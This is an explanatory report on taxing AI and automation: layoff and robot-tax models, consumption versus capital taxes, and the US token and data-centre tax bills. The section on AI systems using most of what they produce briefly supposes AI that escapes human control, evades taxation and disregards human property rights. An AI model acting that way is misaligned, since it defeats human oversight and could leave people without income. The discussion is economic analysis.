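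*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow. Suppose a displaced worker would repay $1.50 in three years for $1 today but cannot find a lender. The firm that automates can borrow, so it weighs costs now against savings later at an ordinary interest rate. It therefore accepts terms that the worker, who bears much of the cost now, would refuse. If automation arrives more slowly, fewer workers are in this position at once.

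Beraja and Zorzi estimate in a working paper that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4%. The tax would end after roughly 40 years, once existing workers had changed occupation or retired, because new workers can train for less exposed jobs. Slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous. But the argument is weaker in a country that replaces most of a displaced worker's income for as long as retraining takes, since that deals with the borrowing problem directly.

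### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proposes the largest tax. They argue that automation can hurt even the firms that automate, because laid-off workers are also customers. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves by laying someone off, but the loss from that worker's reduced spending is spread across every firm in the industry.

Their model has N identical firms. A job costs a wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each layoff therefore costs the industry ℓ in sales, where:

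ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $80,000, AI costs $24,000 per job and a layoff saves the firm $56,000. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, so each loses $56,000 of income. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so ℓ is $28,000. With seven firms, the one that makes the layoff loses $4,000 of sales and its six rivals lose $24,000 in total.

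The cost of fitting AI into the business keeps firms from automating everything. In this example, the cost per job starts at zero and rises by $800 for each further 1% of jobs automated. A firm acting alone gains $52,000 from a layoff before that cost, so it automates 65% of jobs. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $28,000 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

| | Each firm decides alone | All firms decide together |
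|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit per original job, compared with no automation | $1,300 | $4,900 |
| Wage income lost | 45.5% | 24.5% |

Both owners and workers do worse in the first column. Firms cannot avoid this by foreseeing it, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it also pays more in wages. The outcome can be even worse when AI saves little. If AI cost $60,000 per job and nothing to integrate, each firm would save $20,000 per layoff and bear only $4,000 of the resulting lost sales, so all seven would lay off everyone. Each would then be $8,000 per job worse off than if none had automated.

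Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a corrective tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that the layoff costs other firms:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With seven firms, the tax is $24,000 per job. It lowers the private gain from a layoff to $28,000, and firms stop layoffs at 35%. With very many firms, the tax approaches $28,000, or 35% of the wage, which is more than the AI itself costs. A monopolist should pay no tax because it bears all the lost sales. The tax could fund retraining, which would raise η, reduce the harm from each layoff and allow the tax to fall over time.

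They compare the tax with five other remedies. A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand however many workers a firm lays off, so it does not affect how many it lays off. It may increase layoffs by attracting new firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A proportional tax on profits takes the same percentage of any profit, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

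Retraining and better income support reduce the problem, but they eliminate it only if displaced workers recover all their pay. Giving workers shares in the firm also helps, since they spend part of the profits. But no firm would do this voluntarily, because in the example each dollar it gives workers brings back about 7 cents in sales. An agreement among the firms to limit layoffs would work only if all of them joined and kept to it, and each firm would profit by breaking it.

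The result depends on several assumptions, and the strongest is that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, as in the basic model. In an extension where they spend some, the problem disappears if the share they spend is at least ℓ divided by the saving per job. In the example that is $28,000 out of $56,000, or half, the same share as workers spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners spend less of their income than workers do, and that no amount of spending is enough when AI saves less than the sales it destroys. But profits that owners save can also pay for investment, which creates demand for other industries' products. The model also leaves out central banks, which usually cut interest rates when spending is weak.

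The treatment of prices is also unusual. Firms in the basic model always produce the same amount and sell it for whatever customers will pay, so layoffs reduce the price but not the quantity. Customers gain from lower prices, but the paper's measure of welfare counts only wages and profits in dollars. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this understates the gains to consumers when AI also increases output. Competing firms would normally pass their cost savings on to customers, who could then spend more elsewhere, but firms in the model do not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, without a formal model, that price competition would change the size of the problem but not remove it, since layoffs would still reduce total spending.

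The result also depends on displaced workers ending up worse off. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would add to demand, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses of earnings in the past, which supports the paper's assumption. The model may understate the harm because it has a single industry, whereas layoffs in a real economy would also reduce sales in other industries.

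The paper suggests testing the theory by looking for falling profits in industries with mass layoffs, a combination that standard theory would struggle to explain. That pattern has not appeared on a large scale so far, and US corporate profits are at a record share of national income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, and they do not claim that the trap has already closed. The 35% tax is likewise an illustration of the formula with assumed values.

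### How large a tax, and for how long

In some recent models, there is no case for taxing AI or robots. Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* compares taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, automation equipment and consumption in a model fitted to the US economy. When automation becomes more productive, the best robot tax is zero, because the tax discourages too much investment over the long run. This result could change if machines became much closer substitutes for workers than they are now. Even then, one remedy the paper finds is to raise the consumption tax and pay the proceeds to displaced workers.

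This result conflicts less with the case for temporary taxes than it seems to. Nakatani and Miyamoto compare economies that have finished adjusting, and Rebelo and colleagues also find a rate of zero at that point. The disagreement would be about the decades of adjustment, which Nakatani and Miyamoto's comparison leaves out.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) suggests taxing the workers whose pay rises because of AI, rather than AI itself. The tax is just high enough to keep the wages of workers who compete with AI at their previous level. Since AI increases total output, the taxed workers are still better off. The necessary rate rises and then falls as AI becomes more productive. The proposal shows how well production efficiency works when the government can tax each kind of worker separately. Real income taxes cannot easily do that, and the case for a robot tax began with this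 limitation.

A few models support a lasting tax. In *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax*, people invest only out of their wages. Automation lowers wages and therefore investment, so a permanent robot tax can raise both output and welfare. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find that workers would vote to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and use the money for a partial basic income. This tax falls on capital in general and reflects only workers' interests. Growiec and colleagues also recommend an AI tax that would last as long as AI depressed pay for cognitive work.

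In models that calculate a rate for redistribution, the tax is small, between 1% and about 6% of a robot's price. In those that cover the transition, it falls as robots spread or as displaced generations retire. Acemoglu and colleagues suggested a higher tax of 10.15% as a fallback, but it covers only some machines. The much higher rate in *The AI Layoff Trap* depends on a loss of consumer demand that has not yet appeared in profits. That tax, too, should shrink as workers find new jobs.

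A tax this small would also replace little of the lost revenue. At 3.7%, the example firm would pay $7,400, about 6% of the $122,400 in payroll tax that its ten workers used to generate.

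## What can be taxed if wages shrink as a share of income

US governments take most of their revenue from labour. If AI cut labour's share of income deeply, they would have to tax something else, and economists disagree about what. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a Brookings Institution working paper, divides the future into two stages. In the post-labour economy, AI does most of the work, but people still own the AI and consume what it produces. Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption at this stage. In the AGI economy, named after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all valuable work), AI systems also use most of what they produce, for example to build data centres and power plants, and people consume little of it. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood's shorter article,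 *The future of tax policy* (2026), calls this second stage hypothetical but not implausible, and discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

### The most a tax on wages can raise

A higher tax on wages takes more of each dollar earned, but it also leads people to work less. At some rate the two effects balance, and any further increase reduces revenue. Korinek and Lockwood calculate this rate from two quantities. The first is α, the capital share of income, which makes the labour share 1 − α. The second is ε, the responsiveness of work to pay. People work about ε% less if they keep 1% less of their pay.

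At a tax rate τ, workers keep 1 − τ of their pay, and hours worked are proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. Because labour is only one input, output falls by less than hours do. Revenue is the tax rate times the labour share times output, so:

revenue ∝ τ · (1 − α) · (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

This is greatest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by the labour share gives the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output:

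(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Capital share (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 75% | 49% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |

US taxes at all levels of government come to about 25% of GDP. In principle a labour tax alone could raise that much until the labour share fell below about 29%, but the practical limit would come much sooner. With a capital share of 35%, a 75% labour tax would halve working hours and cut output by more than a third, compared with no labour tax. The formula also measures revenue as a share of output, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that if AI greatly increased output, wages could still rise in dollars while shrinking as a share.

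ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) relies on that distinction. ITIF estimates that the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 21% within ten years to keep tax revenue below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. It considers such a fall close to implausible, because the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. But this test is easy to pass, because the model has GDP growing by more than 4% a year, apparently including inflation. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion after ten years would have lost about a third of its revenue relative to GDP. On the other hand, ITIF assumes that income moving from wages to capital yields no tax, which exaggerates the loss.

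### Why a consumption tax reaches wealth

If a government adds a 25% tax to the price of everything people buy, someone who earns $100 and spends it immediately gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. A 20% tax on wages would have the same effect. If the same person instead saves the $100 for a year at 7%, it grows to $107 and buys $85.60 of goods. That is 7% more than $80, so the tax has not reduced the return on saving.

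The consumption tax also falls on existing savings. Someone with $100,000 when the tax begins can buy only $80,000 of goods with it, whether they spend it this year or in 20 years. This works like a one-off 20% levy on wealth, and people cannot avoid it by saving less in future. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth. They think an explicit wealth levy is impractical, partly because owners would regard it as expropriation, and a consumption tax does much the same thing less openly.

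By contrast, savers pay a tax on the normal return every year. If it takes 30% of a 7% return, $100 grows to about $420 in 30 years, compared with $761 without the tax. This gives people a reason to spend earlier, and the economy builds fewer machines. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can always abolish such a tax, raise the consumption tax and adjust the labour tax in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

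Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace every US tax, because consumption is about two-thirds of income. If wages disappeared, the rate could in theory go far higher. Under a 900% tax, a person who spent $1,000 would get $100 of goods, and the government would share out the other $900 equally among everyone. As the rate rose further, people would consume nearly the same amount however much wealth they started with, and the return on saving would not change. They treat this as a theoretical limit.

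Evasion and administrative costs would keep the actual rate much lower. People would also do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand to avoid the tax on a dishwasher. Today economists generally favour a uniform rate, because the damage taxes do to work matters more than such distortions. Korinek and Lockwood expect that to change as labour becomes less important. Governments might then set higher rates on goods used alongside untaxed activities, or on digital services that are easy to monitor.

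In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School doubts that such refinements would be worth the trouble. He also thinks the change would be less drastic than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and US income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households, because they can deduct many kinds of saving. In their final version, Korinek and Lockwood accept that current tax systems are fairly well placed in this respect.

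Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same amount, a universal basic income. Weinzierl suspects this would do little to help societies cope with mass displacement, and suggests using the revenue to top up earnings instead. The top-ups could cover work that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today. Bastani and Waldenström (2024) also warn that basic income schemes could weaken incentives to work. Korinek and Lockwood think support should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact or a structure to the day.

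The disagreement is partly about timing. While people can still produce things of value, discouraging work reduces output. Once AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply, keeping people in jobs adds little to output, and the case for top-ups depends on work's other benefits.

### The case for taxing capital sooner

Korinek and Lockwood generally prefer consumption taxes, but if evasion or politics limits how high the consumption tax can go, they recommend adding a modest tax on the normal return, because a small tax on capital barely affects saving but still narrows the gap between rich and poor. Their proof that nobody loses from abolishing the capital tax assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that people's relative earning power never changes. Someone who cannot borrow or save would pay the higher consumption tax and gain nothing from better returns on saving.

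In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel object that a consumption tax leaves ownership unchanged. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, they put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become about as unequal as wealth, or more so.

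Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving. But the people who save most and invest best would still end up owning almost everything, along with the political power that goes with it. They recommend a progressive worldwide tax on capital, with the heaviest rates on large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less. They accept that a capital tax would slow growth even more than such taxes do now, because growth would depend on accumulating capital.

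*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also favours capital taxes. In it, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots become the scarce input and nearly all income goes to their owners. They conclude that inequality would fall most if the government either gave everyone a share of the capital or taxed capital and paid out the proceeds equally. In their framework a consumption tax does less, since it misses the income that owners save. They deliberately leave out how people would respond to the taxes, so their ranking of policies by inequality does not count the loss of investment that worries Korinek and Lockwood.

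Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as they still had jobs. If savers insist on a 7% return after tax, a 30% tax on capital income means that a project must earn 10% before tax, so nobody funds projects that would have earned 8% or 9%. With less equipment, workers produce less and their wages fall. If robots can easily replace workers, firms cut back on capital even more when it becomes expensive. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. Albrecht adds that even if the labour share fell to zero, governments could tax consumption or land.

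How much of the tax burden falls on workers depends on how strongly savers respond, and Katz and Zwick questioned Acemoglu and colleagues on this point. Albrecht's basic model assumes that savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, so workers bear the whole burden.

Some support for taxing capital comes from the AI industry. According to Fortune (2026), a policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026 suggests higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, as well as "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". Gordon and Patel mention another option, ending step-up in basis, a US rule that permanently exempts gains from income tax if the owner dies before cashing them in.

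Weinzierl gives a different reason for taxing capital. He argues that taxes also make people accept the economic and political system as legitimate, which can be worth more than the investment they discourage. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, although standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl expects people to feel more strongly about taxing capital when the owners of AI have become enormously rich. However, legitimacy is hard to weigh against lost growth, and he does not estimate either.

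### Taxing economic rent

The argument about investment does not apply to rent. The AI supplier with no competitors could charge the example firm up to $861,200 a year. If the service costs $200,000 to provide, including a normal return, the supplier's rent at that fee is $661,200. A 90% tax on the rent would leave the supplier $66,120, and it would still do best by charging $861,200, because a lower fee would earn it less and a higher one would lose the customer. A tax that leaves firms' choices unchanged cannot prevent layoffs, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found, but it is very useful for raising money.

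Rent can come from anything that competitors cannot reproduce. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets, as well as monopoly power in AI. Capital income is now only about a third of output, so they see limited benefit in separating rent from the normal return. If the capital share rose to 80%, the benefit would be much greater.

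Rent is hard to separate from other profit because a high profit may only be the reward for taking a risk. For example, investors might put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. If nine fail and one ends up worth $1.2 billion, the investors make 20% on their $1 billion. If they would not have taken the risk for less, none of their $200 million profit is rent, even though the successful company gained $1.1 billion on $100 million. A 50% tax on that gain would take $550 million and leave the investors with $650 million. They would not have invested if they had expected that tax.

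A cash-flow tax avoids the problem. The government refunds half of every investment at the start and takes half of whatever comes back. The investors then put in $500 million and receive $600 million, which is still a 20% return. This is expensing, except that the government must pay the tax saving in cash even when a company has no profits, and the company cannot also deduct interest. In the example, the government pays $450 million to companies that fail. Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses equally is hard to put into practice.

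Seemingly fixed resources create a similar difficulty. Companies find new deposits of rare earths if searching is profitable, so the supply can grow. Trammell and Patel note that buyers pay a single price for farmland and its irrigation system, so a tax authority has to guess the value of the bare land. They also estimate that natural resources account for at most about 5% of global income, and expect this share to stay low for a long time. This limits what taxing them could raise, so taxes on land alone could not replace labour taxes. Monopoly profits may be a larger source of revenue if AI remains concentrated in a few companies.

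If a government cannot tell rent from the normal return, it has to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is then higher than it would be on the normal return alone, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does no harm.

### If AI systems use most of what they produce

Consumption taxes fail if little of what the economy makes reaches human consumers. This could happen if AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes. It could also happen with people in charge, if a few owners of AI consumed all they wanted and reinvested the rest.

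Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which an AI entity owns all capital, spends some of its output on its own aims and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on the revenue from a tax on that capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing it to harvesting a tree, because taking more now leaves a smaller tree next year.

In the model, capital would grow by a factor g each year without the tax, after the AI's own spending. A tax at rate τ slows the growth to (1 − τ)g. People consume the tax revenue, which is τg times the capital stock in the first year and then grows along with the stock. The value of consumption is its logarithm, so each 1% increase is worth the same at any level. People value next year's consumption at β times this year's. Adding up all future years, the part of their welfare that depends on the tax is:

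ln τ/(1 − β) + β · ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of a larger harvest, and the second is the cost of slower growth. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/τ = β/[(1 − β)(1 − τ)], which simplifies to:

τ = 1 − β

With β = 0.96, a common estimate, the best tax rate is 4%, regardless of how productive the AI is or what its goals are. This result depends on logarithmic utility. Korinek and Lockwood also calculate a variant in which people care more about keeping their consumption even over time. Because these people expect to be much richer later, they want to take more now, and the best rate is about 11% if capital grows by 20% a year before tax.

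These rates apply to the whole capital stock, not only to the year's profit, so they are not comparable with today's 21% corporate tax. If $100 of capital grows to $120, a 4% tax takes $4.80, which is 24% of the gain. The 11% tax takes about $12.70, nearly two-thirds of the gain. At these growth rates, the lower tax would raise more revenue per year than the higher one after about 14 years.

The model assumes that the AI entity cannot hide its capital, move it or refuse to pay. Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them, and suspects that "taxation will not really be meaningful" in that case. Growiec and colleagues agree that if AI took over the economy and disregarded human property rights, people would get whatever income it chose to give them, possibly none. The harvesting rule makes sense only while people can enforce it. It could apply to a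 few very rich owners who reinvest nearly everything, or to an AI system that a government or charity runs for the public. Such a system could follow the rule without a tax, by spending 1 − β of its resources on people each year.

### Which AI taxes fit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood sort the proposed AI taxes according to whether they fall on consumption or on capital.

| Tax | What it amounts to | When it is appropriate |
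|---|---|---|
| Token tax on final use | Consumption tax | Post-labour economy |
| Tax on digital services sold to consumers | Consumption tax | Post-labour economy |
| Tax on robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption tax | Post-labour economy |
| Compute tax on chips and computing power | Capital tax | Mainly the AGI economy |
| Robot tax on owning or operating robots | Capital tax | Mainly the AGI economy |

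They would exempt businesses from the token tax to preserve production efficiency, so the example firm would pay nothing on its $200,000 of AI services, while a person using a chatbot at home would pay the tax. A compute or robot tax could supplement consumption taxes earlier if those reached their limit. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adopts the same two stages but considers only the post-labour economy, because the AGI economy appears only in the most extreme forecasts.

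Growiec and colleagues rank token taxes last for reducing inequality. Such a tax could help at first, while AI companies earn a large share of income. But the researchers expect AI software to become so abundant that income shifts to the owners of chips and robots, and a token tax would then raise little revenue. This makes the tax less promising as a long-term source of revenue, but matters less for the next few years.

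Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge one more reason to tax compute, robots or tokens early. A tax on technology that replaces workers could push companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. This would work only while labour still had value, so the tax would have to come before the economy became fully post-labour.

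## Taxes on tokens, computing power and AI revenue

A tax on AI usage has to apply to something companies can record and tax officials can check. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so tokens are the obvious choice. A government could instead tax what customers pay, how long the chips run, how much data the chips process or how much electricity they use. The choice determines how heavy the tax becomes as AI gets cheaper and which companies can escape it.

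### How AI companies meter and bill usage

A language model breaks text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The supplier counts the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes back. Writing takes more computing than reading, so the supplier usually charges more for it. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a customer who sends a 3,000-token contract and gets a 1,000-token summary pays 0.6 cents plus 1 cent, or 1.6 cents. Many models also write out reasoning that the customer never sees. If the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before the summary, the customer pays 10.6 cents for an answer of the same length.

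Other customers pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing. A person on a $20 subscription might use $2 worth of tokens one month and $60 worth the next. The supplier still counts the tokens to control its own costs. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, bases his case for a token tax on these records. He points out that AI companies must already track usage to know what to charge their largest customers.

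### A fixed charge or a percentage of the price

A token tax can be a fixed amount per million tokens or a percentage of their price. Suppose the example firm's $200,000 buys 20 billion tokens at an average of $10 per million. The table compares a tax of 50 cents per million tokens with a tax of 3% of the price, before and after prices fall.

| | Firm's yearly bill before tax | Tax at 50 cents per million | Tax at 3% of the price |
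|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens at $10 per million | $200,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 20 billion tokens at 50 cents per million | $10,000 | $10,000 | $300 |
| 400 billion tokens at 50 cents per million | $200,000 | $200,000 | $6,000 |

As the price falls, the fixed charge rises from 5% to 100% of it without any change in the law. The percentage tax stays the same share of the price, but in the second row it raises only $300 from a firm whose AI still does the work of ten people. Growiec and colleagues expected token taxes to raise little in the long run for a similar reason.

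A fixed charge per token also raises some prices by a larger percentage than others. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 25% to the $2 price of input tokens and 5% to the $10 price of output tokens. It doubles the price of a small model that costs 50 cents and barely changes the price of the best models. That would discourage cheap uses of AI, such as sorting email, far more than expensive ones, such as writing software, which may be more likely to replace a well-paid employee.

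Tokens are so small that a tax rate that sounds tiny can be prohibitive. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process, Bloomberg Government reported in May. His plan did not specify the fraction. If the unit is a token, a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000 per million tokens, or 100 times a price of $10 per million. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

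### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, uses percentages. He introduced it in August 2026 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Its main purposes, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), are to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration, a jobs programme that the tax would fund.

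The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would place an annual tax on certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A small model that only reads X-rays would probably fall outside the tax. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law. The Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and could suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies.

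A company would work out two amounts and pay the larger:

token tax = token rate × fair market value of the tokens processed

transaction tax = transaction rate × (payments for AI services + covered transactions with related companies)

The token tax starts at 2% and the transaction tax at 3%, so the token tax is larger only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its sales. These three imaginary companies show when that happens.

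| Company | AI sales | Market value of its tokens | 3% of sales | 2% of token value | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all its tokens at the market price | $10 billion | $10 billion | $300 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Also runs a large free chatbot | $10 billion | $18 billion | $300 million | $360 million | $360 million |
| Uses its model only in its own free search engine | none | $10 billion | none | $200 million | $200 million |

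The last two rows assume that tokens count even if nobody pays for them. PRIA refers to the tokens a company processes, which would include free ones. The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to the tokens that companies sell. If only sold tokens counted, the search engine would owe nothing and the company with the free chatbot would owe $300 million.

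Casar told the New York Times, in an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that he wanted the double calculation to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token" to reduce their tax. Without the rule on related companies, an AI developer could sell $200 million worth of access to a sister company for $10 million and report only $10 million of sales. The sister company could then use the access in products that the tax does not cover.

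If the example firm's tokens are worth the $200,000 it pays for them, the two amounts are $4,000 and $6,000, so the supplier owes $6,000. If the supplier passes the whole tax on to the firm, the firm still saves $655,200 a year by automating. The firm whose AI services cost $850,000 would keep its ten workers, as it would under a 3.7% robot tax, because the $25,500 tax would exceed its saving.

The sponsors say the tax would help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job. Its starting rate of 3% on AI services is less than half the 7.65% payroll tax that employers pay on wages. The gap in dollars is much wider because AI costs the example firm far less than its workers did. The AI tax would have to be 30.6% to replace the $61,200 in payroll tax that the firm no longer pays.

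### Linking the rate to unemployment

Both rates depend on U-4, an unemployment measure published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The official unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5.0% or lower. Above that, formulas in the bill increase both rates as U-4 rises. If the transaction rate reached 10%, for example, the supplier would owe $20,000 for serving the example firm. Some companies might accept a 10% rate. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its token usage.

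The link means that lawmakers do not have to predict how many jobs AI will eliminate. It also partly addresses an objection from the Tax Foundation, which argues that nobody has found evidence of massive disruption and that it is misguided to design policy as if it were imminent. The think tank cites an unemployment rate of 4.4%, at which the bill's lowest rates would probably apply. Casar would rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than risk being unprepared.

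But U-4 is a rough measure of the harm AI does. It leaves out a translator who loses a job and finds worse-paid work, or one who retires early. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the tax rates would not depend on the results. U-4 also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up even though AI had not caused the job losses, and at a time when many of the AI companies' customers were short of money.

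Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong. The higher rates would not apply in that case, but companies would still pay the 3% on their AI sales, which could grow enormously if AI made employees more productive rather than replacing them.

### Firms that run their own models

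The example firm could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers instead of buying AI services from its supplier. The sponsors say that a company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

The transaction tax wouldn't apply because there is no sale, so the firm would presumably owe the token tax. If companies that host the same model would charge $50,000 for the firm's usage, that would be the fair market value, and the tax would be $1,000.

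The firm would have to count its own tokens, which commercial suppliers do routinely but a small business running a free model may not. Someone would also have to decide whether the model had reduced workforce costs. This would be easy if the ten workers left in the month the model arrived. But if the firm doubled its sales without hiring anyone, its payroll would be unchanged, even though its costs would be lower than they might have been. Wamhoff and colleagues raised the same difficulty about law firms that recruit fewer associates. The usual token tax avoids this problem by charging every paying user, whatever they use the AI for.

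### Taxes on data centres

Governments can tax data centres without counting tokens. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102) days after Casar's bill. Leddy reports that it would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe $8.76 million.

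Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a tax on 176 billion kilowatt-hours. US data centres used about that much in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. The cost to customers would be small. If electricity makes up 5% of the example firm's AI bill and costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax on the firm's 125,000 kilowatt-hours would be $1,250, or about 0.6% of the bill.

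An electricity tax encourages efficiency, since an operator that does the same work with less power pays less. The tax on each task will therefore fall as chips improve, much as a percentage tax raises less when prices fall. The tax also applies to all computing in a large data centre, including video streaming and bank records. Tax officials don't have to define AI, but the tax is poorly targeted at the gains from automation. Salinas would spend the money on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste and infrastructure, so her bill addresses the local costs of data centres more than lost wages.

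Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, according to Osmonbekov. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) describes this as one of several plans from progressives to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Warren would spend the revenue on workers.

Senator Ron Wyden's plan would end expensing for data centres and add an excise tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate them in the United States. Gross receipts are total sales, with no deduction for costs. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, two operators with sales of $1 billion each would both owe $10 million, which would be 20% of profit for an operator with $950 million of costs and 1.4% for one with $300 million.

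A company that runs data centres only for its own products, as a social network might, has no receipts from computing. Congress would need to set a notional price for that computing, or the tax would favour companies large enough to own their data centres over those that rent space in someone else's.

The Senate Finance Committee paper that sets out Wyden's plan justifies the tax mainly by the harm data centres do, rather than by job losses. Data centres compete with housing for land and with factories for skilled labour, use water in dry regions, make noise and push up energy prices. A tax on receipts reflects these harms only loosely, because two data centres with equal sales pay the same even if only one is in a drought area. Wyden still wants the revenue to go first to people harmed by economic changes from AI. The paper invited comments until the end of August, especially on how to use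 the revenue, and Wyden planned to publish a discussion draft in the autumn.

### What counts as a token, or as computing

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who also asked what counts as one robot, doubts that tax authorities can define a token, since digital data can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged infinite number of ways." Each developer decides how its models break up text, so the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in two models. H.R. 10044 defines tokens broadly, as discrete units of data, according to Leddy.

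This is a serious objection to a fixed charge. If a developer redesigned its model so that each token covered twice as much text, the example firm would use 10 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, and a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $5,000 instead of $10,000. The objection matters much less for the bill, which taxes the market value of tokens. Customers would pay about $20 per million for the new tokens, so the firm's 10 billion tokens would still be worth $200,000.

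The harder problem for a tax on value is deciding what tokens are worth. Suppose a supplier lists its model at $10 per million tokens but charges large customers $6. The example firm's 20 billion tokens are worth $200,000 at the first price and $120,000 at the second, so the token tax is either $4,000 or $2,400. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, its tokens have no price, and officials would have to estimate their value from similar models. The transaction tax avoids this problem because it applies to what the customer paid, and it comes to $3,600 on a $120,000 bill. The transaction tax, Casar's second measure, is therefore most useful where customers buy AI openly, and the token tax is most useful where they do not.

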